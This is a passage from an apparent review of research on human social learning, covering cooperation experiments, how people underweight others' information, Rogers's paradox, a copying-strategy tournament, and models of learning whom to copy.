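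Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, ran this game with 616 participants in Switzerland. Participants never saw what their groupmates earned, so they could not copy others based on earnings. After each of nine rounds, some participants saw only their own earnings, some saw only others' contributions (individually or as a group average), some saw both and some saw neither.

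Contributions fell from 49% to 18% of the money available among participants who saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only contributions. Contributions also fell faster when participants saw their own earnings as well as contributions than when they saw contributions alone. A participant who understood the rules could have calculated her earnings from the contributions, so seeing them should have made no difference.

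Many participants did not understand the rules well. Before the main game, they played one round with computers instead of people, so their contributions could not help anyone. Even so, 82% contributed something. Average contributions to computers fell from 41% before the main game to between 27% and 35% after it, and fell most among participants who had seen their own earnings. This is good evidence that they had learned how the game pays, because disappointment with other people would not explain giving less to computers.

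The evidence against conditional cooperation is weaker. Contributions fell about 0.9 percentage points per round faster among participants who saw others' contributions than among those who saw nothing, a difference that was not statistically significant. But only 21 groups saw nothing, and the margin of error allows for a difference of up to about 2.2 points, which is larger than the 1.7-point difference between participants who saw their own earnings and those who saw others' contributions.

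Van den Berg and colleagues have better evidence that some people do copy success. They added random noise to every payoff, so cooperators sometimes earned more than defectors by luck. Defectors who saw this were more likely to switch to cooperation, and the effect was as strong as that of a defector's success on cooperators. Someone who had worked out the game and wanted to earn the most would not switch, because defecting still paid more on average. The players had completed a questionnaire to make sure they understood the payoffs.

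### Comparing the explanations

None of the three simple explanations accounts for all of these results:

| Observation | Conditional cooperation | Own-payoff learning | Copying the successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators keep cooperating more often when more neighbours cooperate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defectors do not become more cooperative when more neighbours cooperate | No | Yes | Partly |
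| Players switch to an action that no neighbour is using | No | Yes, as a trial | No |
| Contributions fall faster when players see their own earnings | No | Yes | No |
| Players switch to cooperation after seeing cooperators earn more by luck | No | No | Yes |
| Players who reciprocate look up the group's median contribution | Yes | No | No |

In *Reciprocity in groups*, Kurzban and DeScioli let players choose whether to see the lowest, median or highest contribution before making their own. The median is useful to a player who wants to match what others typically give, but it does not identify the highest earner.

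All three explanations account for the first observation, which researchers cite most often as evidence of conditional cooperation. A player who copies success will also tend to keep cooperating when most of her neighbours do, because she sees fewer successful defectors.

Hou and colleagues model players who both copy neighbours and learn from their own payoffs. A player who reconsiders her action sometimes copies a neighbour, and she is slightly more likely to copy a more successful one. At other times she tries the opposite action for a while and keeps it only if it seems to give her a higher payoff than the old one.

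With the Plön payoffs, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 6. Suppose she tries defecting. She earns 10 at first, but as her neighbours start to defect too, her earnings fall to 7 and then to 4. She keeps defecting if she judges the trial by its average of 7, but goes back to cooperating if she judges it by the final 4. In the model, cooperation therefore spreads more easily when players try an action for longer, because they have time to see how their neighbours respond.

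This model reproduces the moody pattern and the larger effect of a player's own payoffs. Hou and colleagues also use it to explain why fixed networks helped cooperation in an experiment by David Rand and colleagues, while fixed grids did not in Traulsen's. They point out that cooperators explored more than defectors in Traulsen's experiment and less in Rand's. But Traulsen's rates, 28% for cooperators and 25% for defectors, differ by less than the margin of error. Hou and colleagues also say that the ratio of benefit to cost exceeded the number of neighbours in both experiments, but Traulsen's payoffs give a ratio of 3 with four neighbours. The different results may therefore be partly due to the payoffs.

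Hou and colleagues also try to match only the general patterns found in experiments, not the measured numbers. Their model has several adjustable features, including how long trials last and how players weigh their results, so matching known patterns supports it less than correctly predicting a new experiment would.

Hou and colleagues assume that each player sometimes experiments and sometimes copies, but different people may also follow different rules. Of the 145 participants who looked up information in all three of van den Berg's social games, 92 favoured the same kind each time: 69 looked mainly at choices and 23 mainly at success. Van den Berg and colleagues warn that a statistical analysis that treats everyone as alike can miss both groups. They cite a study of social dilemmas in 14 Indian villages that found no sign that people copied either the majority or the successful. Some villagers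 might still have copied the majority and others the successful. Researchers could have checked this by first sorting villagers by the information they wanted.

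## How much weight people give to what others know

Whether people watch the majority or the top earner, they have to decide how far to trust what they see over what they already know. Rational choice theory and theories of cultural evolution agree that people should use information from others when it is easy to get and reliable. In many experiments, people underuse this social information, meaning that they give others' choices or advice less weight than would maximise their own accuracy or earnings.

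### When players should have followed others

In the urn game, a player should guess against her own ball when the earlier guesses outweigh it. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 such experiments to find out how often players do this. The data contain 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to an extract in Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*.

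The best guess in each case is hard to determine because it depends on how informative the earlier guesses were, and real players make mistakes. Weizsäcker therefore estimated it from the results. Suppose that 50 players in one experiment saw two guesses of A and drew a ball that favoured B. If the urn was A in 30 of those cases, guessing A would have been right 60% of the time, so the best choice was to follow the others. This method needs no assumption about how the earlier players reasoned.

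A player who knew how reliable the others' guesses were would go against her ball whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right. The average player did so only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. When following others was best, most choices were wrong, and players earned 53% of the possible payoffs. Weizsäcker notes that this is only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

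Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, object that Weizsäcker's method makes players look worse than they are. Experimenters tell players how likely each urn is and how often a ball matches it, but the method in effect estimates these figures again from the balls that players happened to draw. Suppose a situation arises 12 times, and the true chance that the player's ball points to the wrong urn is 45%. If the ball happens to be wrong seven times, the method puts the chance at 58% and counts every player who trusted her ball as mistaken. In four of the experimental treatments, the method implies that the first player should guess against her own ball, although she has no other evidence.

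To show how much this matters, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied the method to hypothetical players who know exactly what others' guesses are worth but sometimes make mistakes, mostly when a mistake would lose them little money. Such players go against their ball half the time when it is as likely to be wrong as right. The method made it look as if they went against it half the time only when the chance that it was wrong reached 56%, or 66% if they made mistakes often.

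They then repeated the analysis with the probabilities players had been told, and used the data only to estimate how people guess. About 95% of their data is also in Weizsäcker's dataset.

| | Weizsäcker's estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ball is wrong when players go against it half the time | 68% | 61% |
| The same chance as odds | 2.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Correct choices when following others was best | 44% | 60% |

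After the correction, players still trust their own signals too much, but this reduces their earnings only modestly. When they should have followed others, they earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned, compared with 93% when they should have followed their own signals. The 87% is not directly comparable with Weizsäcker's 53%, because random guessing would score about 50% on his measure.

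The robustness checks in a web appendix by Weizsäcker fit this conclusion. For situations that arose more than ten times, the fitted lines imply that players go against their signal half the time when it has about a 75% chance of being wrong. That figure falls to about 73% for situations that arose more than 30 times and 66% for those that arose more than 100 times. The apparent bias shrinks as chance affects the results less, though common situations may also be easier to understand. March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer found almost no bias in a later experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, where participants had far more practice than usual.

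### Advice, crops and arrowheads

In *Social information use and social information waste*, Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of five kinds of task, including cascade games. They found 45 clear cases of people underusing information from others, and only a handful of studies that found overuse or no bias. Psychologists call the tendency to give one's own information too much weight egocentric discounting.

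In advice-taking tasks, a person estimates a quantity, sees someone else's estimate and may then revise her own. Researchers measure the weight she gives to the advice:

weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person estimates that Mount Everest is 8,000 metres high, sees someone else's estimate of 9,000 and changes her own to 8,300. She has moved 30% of the way towards the other estimate, so her weight of advice is 0.3. If she has no reason to think that either of them knows more, she should move halfway, a weight of 0.5. Morin and colleagues list 40 such experiments from 17 publications, and in every one the weight was below 0.5 in at least one condition.

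But giving advice too little weight may make her estimate only slightly less accurate. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent with a variance of 1, her expected squared error when she gives the advice a weight of *w* is (1 − *w*)² + *w*². This is 1 if she ignores the advice, 0.58 at a weight of 0.3 and 0.5 at the best weight, so a weight of 0.3 gives her 84% of the possible benefit.

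In a second kind of task, people make an estimate from clues that the experimenter provides, and again they revise it too little. A third kind uses the two-armed bandit. In one experiment, 20 of 55 participants always refused to look at others' choices, although this information was free and would have helped them. In another, participants got no feedback on their own choices but could see what most people with feedback had chosen, and 12 of 40 ignored it.

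In the fourth kind, people designed virtual arrowheads and earned points in simulated hunts. When they had to choose between seeing how their own design performed and seeing other people's designs, they usually chose to see their own results, although copying would have earned them more. Cascade games are the fifth kind.

The ratio of 45 to a handful does not measure how common underuse is, because Morin and colleagues looked for studies that reported underuse and left out some that could have detected it but do not mention it. They say their review is not quantitative proof. The consistency across 40 advice-taking experiments is better evidence, because they all measured much the same thing.

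### Doubting people who disagree

People may underuse what others know mainly when it conflicts with what they know themselves. De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2022) found this in *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment* by asking people for their beliefs before and after they saw their own evidence.

Students judged whether a good was worth 0 or 100, two equally likely values. Each student's private signal was right 70% of the time. The first student saw her signal and stated the probability that the good was worth 100. The second student saw that number and stated her own probability, then saw her private signal and stated another.

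Suppose the first student says 70% and the second agrees. If the second student's signal is also good, she should go up to 84% under Bayes' rule. If it is bad, the two signals cancel out and she should return to 50%. De Filippis and colleagues measured how much weight students gave the signal, where 1 is the weight required by Bayes' rule and 2 is the weight of two such signals. They also ran a version in which one student received both signals. The table gives the median weight on the later signal.

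| | After another student's estimate | After the student's own first signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal confirms the earlier belief | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Signal contradicts the earlier belief | 1.70 | 1.00 |

With a weight of 1.70, a student who starts at 70% and sees a bad signal ends up at about 36% instead of 50%. Students who had received both signals themselves did not overreact this way, so general trouble with conflicting evidence cannot explain the overreaction.

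De Filippis and colleagues propose that a student whose signal disagrees with the first student's estimate decides that the first student probably misread the evidence. A Bayesian would also become somewhat more doubtful of the first student, but she would not give her own signal extra weight because of it. She had already allowed for possible mistakes when she stated her first probability, and her new doubt comes from the signal itself. If she used the signal to discount the first student and then again to revise her estimate, she would be counting it twice.

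To test this explanation, the researchers asked other students how likely it was that the first student had received a good signal. These students lowered their answers substantially after seeing a contradictory signal of their own, while a Bayesian would barely have changed hers. Their doubts were largely unfounded, since first students moved in the wrong direction in only 3.5% of cases. Allowing for these errors, a second student who sees an estimate above 50% should put the probability at 69% instead of 70%.

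### Whose hand drew the ball

Because a stated probability might contain a mistake and a drawn ball cannot, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, tested whether people give the same weight to balls that someone else drew as to balls they drew themselves.

The experimenters recruited 500 adults in Chennai, India, and paired them with strangers. Each pair had to guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, a number between 4 and 16. In most rounds, each person drew one, five or nine balls and could learn what the partner had drawn. In the comparison round, each person drew both sets of balls themselves. The experimenters paid for the accuracy of one randomly chosen guess and split the money equally between the partners, so both gained by pooling what they knew.

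The table shows how much a person's guess rose, on average, for each extra red ball in the second set, net of white balls. The figure would be about 0.72 for someone who maximised expected earnings.

| How the person learned about the second set | Increase in the guess |
|---|---|
| Drew it herself | 0.52 |
| Talked to the partner who drew it | 0.24 |
| Heard the result from the experimenter | 0.07 |
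| Heard it from the experimenter, then talked to the partner | 0.28 |

After a conversation, people gave the balls their partner drew less than half the weight of their own, and they gave them almost none when the experimenter told them the result. Poor communication therefore cannot be the main reason people discounted their partner's draws. This discounting also cost them more than it did in cascade games. Each extra ball people drew themselves raised their expected earnings by 3.31 rupees, but each extra ball their partner drew raised them by only 0.57 rupees after a conversation.

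In a second experiment, with 292 people, some participants sat beside their partner and watched each ball come out of the urn, but still gave their partner's balls 41% less weight than their own. The gap was 17% in an online version with 4,489 participants in Britain and the United States. The online participants never met their partners and drew balls by clicking a button, which may have made their own draws and their partner's feel more alike.

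Marriage changed the result for women but not for men. In *Learning in the Household* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026), 400 married couples in Chennai played the same game. Husbands gave the balls their wives drew 46% less weight than the balls they drew themselves. Wives gave the balls their husbands drew only 10% less weight than their own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the experimenter told husbands exactly what their wives had drawn, they discounted that information by 83%.

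Men and women discounted strangers' draws about equally, so a general difference between the sexes does not explain this. Conlon and colleagues suggest that wives may follow a norm of deferring to their husbands. They also found some evidence that the spouse with more say at home gives more weight to their own draws. When couples had to agree on a joint guess, they weighted both spouses' draws equally.

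### Testing the explanations

Overconfidence is a plausible cause of underuse when people give advice from general knowledge. Morin and colleagues report that more confident people discount advice more. People who are better informed should do so, but the average participant can't be better informed than another participant picked at random. Overconfidence explains much less when the evidence is a drawn ball, because nobody is better than anyone else at drawing one. The first students in De Filippis and colleagues' experiment did not overrate their own signals, which they gave a median weight of exactly 1.

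Doubt about others' competence is sometimes justified, as in the coin-flip task, where many entries were wrong. Doubt also explains why students overreacted to contradictory signals, although their doubt was mostly unfounded. It does not explain why people in Chennai discounted balls they had watched their partners draw. Rivalry does not explain the gap either, because the gap did not shrink when online participants learned that their partner would not be guessing.

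In the arrowhead experiments, people passed up useful designs to see their own results, which fits a taste for finding things out for oneself. Conlon and colleagues found a related effect in an online version of their experiment, where participants did not click to draw their own balls and the computer showed both sets of draws in the same way, labelled as theirs or their partner's. The gap in weight between the two sets fell to 4%, which was not statistically significant, although the gap was still significant in a second estimate that took fuller account of the number of draws. They suggest that people pay more attention to information they obtain through their own actions.

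If so, people may not know that they are discounting anything. In the online experiment, 77% of participants said they had treated both sets of balls alike, yet these participants gave their partner's balls 15% less weight than their own. Forgetting is probably not the whole reason, because participants who recalled both sets perfectly still gave their partner's balls 9% less weight, though the evidence for this gap is borderline.

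Other experiments count against the idea that action is essential. Morin and colleagues cite studies in which people gave too much weight to someone else's estimate merely because it was falsely labelled as their own. They also point out that people who have to ask others for information tend to ask for too much, even when it is worthless. This doesn't look like a general preference for working alone.

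Another objection is that laboratory tasks are artificial. Outside the laboratory, people often have good reason to be wary of advice, because advisers may be dishonest or may face a different problem. A habit of discounting advice could help them there but cost them money in an experiment where their partner's evidence is exactly as good as their own. But revising an estimate after hearing another opinion is ordinary, and some of the tasks that Morin and colleagues reviewed involved medical or epidemiological forecasts. People discount advice less when they are paid for accuracy, but they still discount it. In the two experiments where Conlon and colleagues varied the stakes, raising them by half or doubling them did not reduce the gap.

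People outside the West also underuse social information, although researchers have also blamed this on the individualism of Western participants. Morin and colleagues found clear underuse in Japan and China and among executives of 24 nationalities. Herders in one study discounted social information less than farmers or city-dwellers, but still discounted it.

Finally, people might regard information from others as riskier than their own. Cruz y Celis Peniche tested this in the "Farming Game" by showing everyone the same yields, whether from their own trials or from other players. Participants then made 20 choices between the crop they thought better and another crop with a guaranteed yield. If they saw social information as riskier, those who had learned from other players should have chosen the guaranteed yield more often.

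Compared with people who had learned on their own, participants who saw only players' crops and yields took slightly fewer risks, and those who also saw signs of each player's wealth took slightly more, but neither difference was statistically significant. This makes risk perception an unlikely cause, but the estimates are imprecise. For participants who saw only crops and yields, the data are compatible with odds of taking the risk anywhere from about 40% lower to 50% higher than for people who learned on their own. Participants who felt surer of what they had learned did not take more risks, so risk-taking may be a poor measure of trust.

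Cruz y Celis Peniche suggests that exploring may be more fun than copying. In many earlier experiments, only people who explored got to play, whereas everyone played in the Farming Game. But its participants could not choose how to learn, so it does not show whether they would have explored for fun.

### What underuse means for each account

Rational choice theory can explain some underuse of other people's evidence. A person who thinks that others are careless should discount their choices, and if she is wrong about them, she has a false belief but may still be reasoning correctly. But she should not give a ball less weight just because her partner drew it. An economist could add a lower weight for other people's evidence to the model, but that weight would have to change with whether a person clicks a button or whether the partner is a stranger, a husband or a wife. Predicting it would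 require the kind of knowledge about procedures that Simon asked for.

People's underuse of what others know is also hard to explain with the simplest copying rules. Someone who follows the majority or counts guesses gives her own ball at most as much weight as one other person's guess, but real players seem to give theirs more.

Suppose a player in the urn game with 60% signals counts her own ball as two votes and each earlier guess as one. If she hears two guesses of A and draws a blue ball, the votes are tied, and she may guess the urn her ball suggests when a Bayesian would guess A. If she hears three, she guesses A. This would help explain why short cascades break more easily than the theory predicts while long ones last.

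The same player can give each person's guess too little weight and still trust a crowd too much. Suppose she treats every guess as separate evidence but counts her own ball as much as two guesses. After ten guesses of A and a blue ball, she puts the odds on A at about 26 to 1, compared with 8 to 7 for a Bayesian. Findings that people give too little weight to others' information are therefore compatible with findings of harmful herding.

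Underusing what others know can also benefit other people. Suppose two players have guessed A and everyone knows that the third will guess by her own ball whatever the others said. She is right 60% of the time, compared with 63% if she followed them. But the fourth player can infer the colour of her ball from her guess, which raises his accuracy from 63% to 66%. His gain equals her loss, and players after him can use the information too.

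Someone who cares about the others might therefore choose to rely on her own evidence. Underuse would then be a rational choice with a different aim. Morin and colleagues know of only two studies that bear on this. In one, people who scored higher on a survey of concern for others were more inclined to gather their own information. The other found no such link. Concern for others also cannot explain underuse in Chennai, where people guessed privately after hearing about their partner's balls, and a less accurate guess could only reduce both partners' earnings.

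## When it pays to copy, and how people learn whom to copy

People who underuse what others know would often earn more by copying. But if everyone copied, nobody would discover anything new, and soon there would be nothing worth copying. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) worked out how far copying would spread in an imaginary species whose members either learn for themselves or copy.

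### Rogers's argument

His model also applies to farmers. Suppose one of two seeds suits the valley each year. The right seed earns 10 and the wrong one earns nothing. A farmer who runs a test each year to find the right seed pays 4 for it, so she earns 6 every year. A copier pays nothing and sows whatever a randomly chosen farmer sowed last year. Each year there is a 10% chance that the right seed changes.

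While copiers are rare, a copier almost always copies someone who tested last year. That farmer's seed is still right 90% of the time, so the copier earns 9 on average. As copying spreads, she becomes more likely to copy another copier, whose information was already out of date. If a share *p* of farmers copy, a copier's average payoff is

5 + 5 × 0.8 × (1 − p) / (1 − 0.8p)

| Share who copy | A copier earns | A farmer who tests earns | Average |
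|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 6 | 7.0 |
| 94% | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Everyone | 5.0 | – | 5.0 |

In Rogers's model, natural selection favours whichever way of learning has the higher payoff, so copying spreads until 94% of the population copies. At that point everyone's payoff is 6, the same as if nobody had ever copied. Researchers call this Rogers's paradox because it conflicts with the common belief that learning from each other made humans so successful.

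The cause resembles Banerjee's herd externality. Each new copier gains but makes everyone else's information a little older. These farmers' average earnings would peak at about 7.25 if 62% of them copied. Copying would still earn more than testing at that point, so more farmers would copy.

Rogers concluded that if culture does make people more successful, the reason must be something his model leaves out. The copiers in it pick someone at random, never check the result and never learn in any other way.

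### Copying selectively and checking afterwards

In 1995, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, replied that copying can raise average success if it lets people save their own learning for when it is easy or accurate. Suppose a test costs a farmer 1 in half of all years, when she has time to spare, and 7 in the other half. The average cost is still 4. If everyone tests only in the years when it costs them 1, and those years differ between farmers, half the valley tests each year. A farmer then earns 9 when she tests and 8.3 when she copies, an average of about 8.7. Someone who always copied would earn only 8.3, so pure copying does not take over.

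Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, propose that people copy first and learn for themselves only if the result is unsatisfactory. Suppose a farmer can tell from the seedlings whether she copied the right seed, in time to run a test and sow again. If every farmer copies first and tests only when the copied seed is wrong, they all end up with the right seed each year. Last year's choice is still right 90% of the time, so a farmer earns 10 in nine years out of ten and 6 in the year she has to test and sow again. She averages 9.6, while a farmer among them who only copies averages 9.

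This solution depends on how much checking reduces the payoff. If looking at the seedlings reduced it by more than 0.6, pure copiers would do better and start to spread, but they would not fully restore the paradox. With a reduction of 1, the two types would settle into a mixture in which both earn about 8.3. Enquist and colleagues find that their strategy is stable unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often or copying is much more burdensome than learning for oneself.

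*When does selection favor learning from the old?* makes Rogers's model more realistic by adding age groups, but the paradox remains because pure copying still does not raise average success. Copying raises average success only if it makes people's own learning easier or more accurate. In both replies, it makes learning easier because fewer people run demanding tests.

### Choosing whom to copy

Copiers can also do better than those in Rogers's model by choosing whom to copy. According to Schultner and colleagues, researchers have documented at least 26 such strategies, including copying the majority, copying the successful and copying when uncertain.

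Before their crop experiment, McElreath and colleagues compared strategies in an evolutionary model. Each copier sees three people from the previous generation. The better action gives a good result 75% of the time, and the worse one 25% of the time. The table shows a copier's chance of picking the better action when 80% of people use it, and just after the environment changes, when only 20% do.

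| Rule | 80% use the better action | 20% use the better action |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one person at random | 80% | 20% |
| Copy the majority of three | 90% | 10% |
| Copy the action with the best average result | 90% | 38% |
| Copy the best average, or the majority if results are tied | 92% | 36% |

Copying the majority makes common behavior even more common. This helps as long as most people are right, but it does harm just after circumstances change, when most people are still doing what used to work. Copiers who also see the results of others' choices have a way to notice the change.

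In simulations over 5,000 generations, one of the two rules that use results usually replaced all the others. The one that falls back on the majority won when the environment was fairly stable, and the one that uses results alone won when the environment changed more often. Copying the majority regardless of results won only when the environment hardly ever changed. Individual learning won when the environment changed very fast, unless the better action brought too little benefit to make learning worthwhile.

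This success depends on seeing results clearly and knowing what caused them. McElreath and colleagues give the example of a neighbour whose good health might be due to her diet, her religion or her close family. Someone who can't tell which of these is the cause may copy all three.

The model also assumes that the same action is best for everyone. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla (2025), in *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, drop this assumption. In their simulations, two groups live side by side, and different behaviour suits each. Copying people who share one's social marker, such as an accent or a style of dress, then helps if learning for oneself is unreliable and the marker is a good predictor of what suits a person. For example, they suggest that questioning authority may help a wealthy white man in the United States get a job but get a poor member of a minority arrested.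 A member of a small group who copies the majority, or the richest people she can see, may be copying behaviour that works for those people but not for her.

Copying when uncertain follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a farmer is choosing between two seeds, and a neighbour who is right 70% of the time disagrees with her choice. If the farmer was 55% sure of her choice, she should now be only 34% sure, so she should switch. If she was 95% sure, she should still be 89% sure and keep her choice.

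*Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* reports simulations in which natural selection favoured copying most among agents with an intermediate capacity to represent their environment, and less among those with very little or a great deal. The agents who could work out the least alone were therefore not the ones copying helped most.

### A tournament of strategies

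Models like these compare only a few rules that their designers thought of. For *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell and colleagues (2010) instead offered a €10,000 prize for the best strategy in a computer tournament and received 104 entries.

Each simulated agent could choose among 100 actions. A few had very high payoffs, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an agent could innovate, observe, or use an action it already knew. Innovating revealed the exact payoff of an action the agent did not know. Observing revealed, with some error, another agent's action and payoff. Using a known action was the only way to get a payoff. Agents died at random, and another agent's offspring replaced each one. Agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to be the parent, and the offspring usually inherited the parent's strategy.

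The winner and the runner-up learned almost entirely by observing, although the organisers had expected a mixture of innovating and observing to win. This strategy succeeded even though agents gave up no more to innovate than to observe, and learned nothing new from 53% of observations in the first stage. When the organisers changed the winning program, *discountmachine*, so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last among the ten finalists.

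Copying worked because the agents being copied had already done some selecting among the actions they knew. Suppose payoffs average 10 and follow the same type of distribution as in the tournament. An agent that innovates learns an action worth 10 on average. An agent that copies sees the best action the observed agent knows, which is worth 15 on average if the observed agent knows two actions and about 18 if it knows three. Copying did badly in simulations that removed this selection.

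The winner also allowed for information going out of date. If it had learned *i* rounds ago that an action paid *w*, and estimated that payoffs change with probability *c* per round, it valued the action at

w × (1 − c)^i + average payoff × (1 − (1 − c)^i)

For example, if an action had a payoff of 30 five rounds ago, the average payoff is 10, and a tenth of payoffs change each round, the action's estimated payoff is now about 22. The most successful copier in the tournament therefore used something close to an expected-value calculation, not a crude rule.

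Rogers's problem persisted in the tournament. Strategies that ranked highly tended to earn less than lower-ranked ones when each had a population to itself. Strategies that only copied depended on other agents to discover new actions, or on copying errors to introduce them. The results also depend on the assumption that an action's payoff stays the same however many agents use it, which is not true of many real choices. In the water market, for example, each firm that copied a high output made that output less profitable.

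### What people do

The tournament shows which strategies would succeed, not which ones people use. McElreath and colleagues predicted from their model that the students in their crop experiment would rely mainly on others' results and fall back on the majority, because the better crop could change only every 15 seasons. This rule fitted the data best. Students used others' yields from the first season they could see them. They also looked up yields slightly more often than crops, which suggests that some looked for good harvests first and only then checked what the neighbour had planted.

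On a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is perfect prediction, the combined rule scored about 40% and the second-best rule scored 37%. The difference is reliable but small, and much of what students did fits neither rule. McElreath and colleagues also suspect that students differed in ways that none of the five rules captured.

*The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (Morgan, Rendell and colleagues, 2012) tested nine hypotheses drawn from theoretical models in a series of experiments, because few earlier experiments had compared several strategies across several tasks. Schultner and colleagues regard at least one strategy, copying when uncertain, as well established in both theory and experiments.

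### Learning whom to copy

Theories of cultural evolution usually treat these strategies as fixed rules. Schultner and colleagues argue that people instead learn them from rewards, the same way they learn which food tastes good. They tested this in six experiments with 1,941 participants.

In their model, a person values each option by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. One feature might be the option's colour and another how many people chose it. After each choice, she updates the weights:

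new weight = old weight + learning rate × (reward − expected reward) × feature

Suppose a learner has a learning rate of 0.1, all her weights start at 0, and the social feature is +1 for the option that most others chose and −1 for the other. If she picks a blue square that most others chose and earns 1, her weights on blue and on others' choices both rise to 0.1. If she instead earns 1 from a blue square that most others avoided, her weight on blue still rises to 0.1, but her weight on others' choices falls to −0.1. She will then tend to choose against the majority, even between two colours she has never seen.

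The first experiment put 285 people in nearly this position. For 50 rounds, they chose between two colours, one of which gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. They also saw computer-generated choices presented as those of 100 earlier participants. Most of these choices favoured the better colour for half the participants and the worse colour for the rest. Everyone then chose between two new colours that were equally good. On the first of these trials, 92% of those who had seen the majority be right followed it, compared with 30% of those who had seen it be wrong.

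A fixed tendency to copy the majority can't explain this difference, because participants were assigned to the two groups at random. But participants moved further above 50% after a reliable majority than below it after an unreliable one. This fits the finding that the best version of the model usually included a starting weight on others' choices. People may therefore start with a tendency to copy, whether inborn or learned earlier in life, and then adjust it.

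In a second experiment, participants saw others' average payoffs instead of their choices, and the pattern was the same. About 97% chose the option that paid others more if high payoffs had been a good sign in training, compared with about 34% if high payoffs had been a bad sign. In a third experiment, participants saw both choices and payoffs, and learned to follow whichever had predicted their own rewards. They needed no extra rule to decide between copying the majority and copying the successful when the two conflicted.

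People also applied what they had learned to a different task. In the fifth experiment, participants estimated the number of items on a screen and then saw someone else's estimate. Those who had previously seen a reliable majority moved their own estimates 36% of the way towards the other person's, compared with 27% for those who had seen an unreliable majority.

The sixth experiment tested whether learning about people and learning about colours share one mechanism. If they do, learning from one clue should reduce learning from the other. In the model, a colour that always earns 1 ends up with a weight of 1 if it is the only clue, but about 0.5 if others' choices point to it every time. Participants learned about one pair of colours without seeing others' choices, and about another pair while seeing them. When they later chose between the good colour from each pair, without seeing others'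 choices, they picked the one from the first pair about 65% of the time, although both had earned equal rewards.

### Whether watching changes what an option is worth

Schultner and colleagues describe how people learn how much to trust others. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, instead compared three accounts of what happens in a person's mind when she sees someone choose an option. Seeing the choice might influence only her next decision, lead her to infer what the other person prefers, or make her value the option itself more, as if she had earned something from it.

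In the third account, she updates an option's value whenever she sees someone choose it:

new value = old value + imitation rate × (1 − old value)

With an imitation rate of 0.2, an option worth 0.4 to her rises to 0.52 after one observation and about 0.62 after two.

Participants chose repeatedly between two symbols that won or lost a point with different probabilities. Between their own choices they saw another player choose, but never saw whether that player won or lost. The researchers varied how many choices of each kind came in a row, which let them test whether an observation affected only the next decision. Its influence lasted beyond one choice, and the model in which observation changes an option's value fitted best in experiments with 24, 44 and 302 people.

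This held only when the other player picked the better symbol 80% of the time. When the other player picked it only 20% of the time, a model without copying fitted best. Participants could have done better by choosing the opposite symbol, which would have been right 80% of the time. Most of Schultner's participants did learn to go against an unreliable majority, perhaps because they saw its choices in every round of training.

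The model of Schultner and colleagues predicted choices better than this account in all six of their experiments, but the two are partly about different things. Najar and colleagues showed participants the same two symbols repeatedly, so participants could store what they had seen as part of a symbol's value. Schultner's key trials used new colours, which had no stored value, so participants could rely only on what they had learned about other people.

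### Deciding whom to follow from moment to moment

In all these experiments, participants chose from a short list and the screen summarised what others had done. Chirkov, Kurvers and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans*, studied copying in a virtual landscape, where people had to turn and look at each other. The 621 participants searched for a hidden, moving resource and earned more the closer they stayed to its centre. Some searched alone and the others in groups of five. The table shows how many more points people in groups earned than those who searched alone.

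| What group members could see | Slow resource | Fast resource |
|---|---|---|
| Where others were | +1,287 | −835 |
| Where others were, and payoffs they chose to share | +3,138 | −299 |
| Where others were, and all their payoffs | +5,236 | +1,710 |

Seeing where others were did not reliably help participants when the resource moved slowly, and it hurt them when the resource moved fast. Groups clearly outperformed lone searchers at both speeds only when all members could see each other's payoffs. In that case, participants responded selectively to where successful people were and which way they were heading.

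This fits the evolutionary model, in which copying others' decisions works badly after a change but copying their results still works. It also helps explain why people can't use the same rule all their lives. Someone who is worth following while she is near the resource no longer is ten seconds later. In simulations by Chirkov and colleagues, following only those who were doing better was the key to good group performance in some environments but not others.

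### Between a rule and a calculation

If people learn whom to copy, it is harder to tell whether they are following a heuristic or calculating. When a person in Schultner and colleagues' model makes a choice, she follows a heuristic, adding up a few weighted features and ignoring why others chose as they did. But her weights move towards the values that earn her the most. After enough practice in a stable setting, she will copy the majority about as often as someone who had worked out how reliable it is. In effect, she applies own-payoff learning to other people's behaviour, which is a plausible explanation of how people could come to act as if they were optimising, as Friedman proposed.

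The experiments count strongly against fixed rules but only weakly against calculation. Someone who had watched a majority pick the worse colour for 50 rounds could reasonably infer that these people choose badly, and then go against them when new colours appeared. Schultner and colleagues compared their model with fixed rules and with the account of Najar and colleagues, but not with a Bayesian model of this kind of inference, and they acknowledge that their model does not cover inference about others. *A Bayesian approach to the evolution of social learning* (Perreault, Moya and Boyd, 2012) treats individual and social learning within a single Bayesian model, instead of as separate processes.

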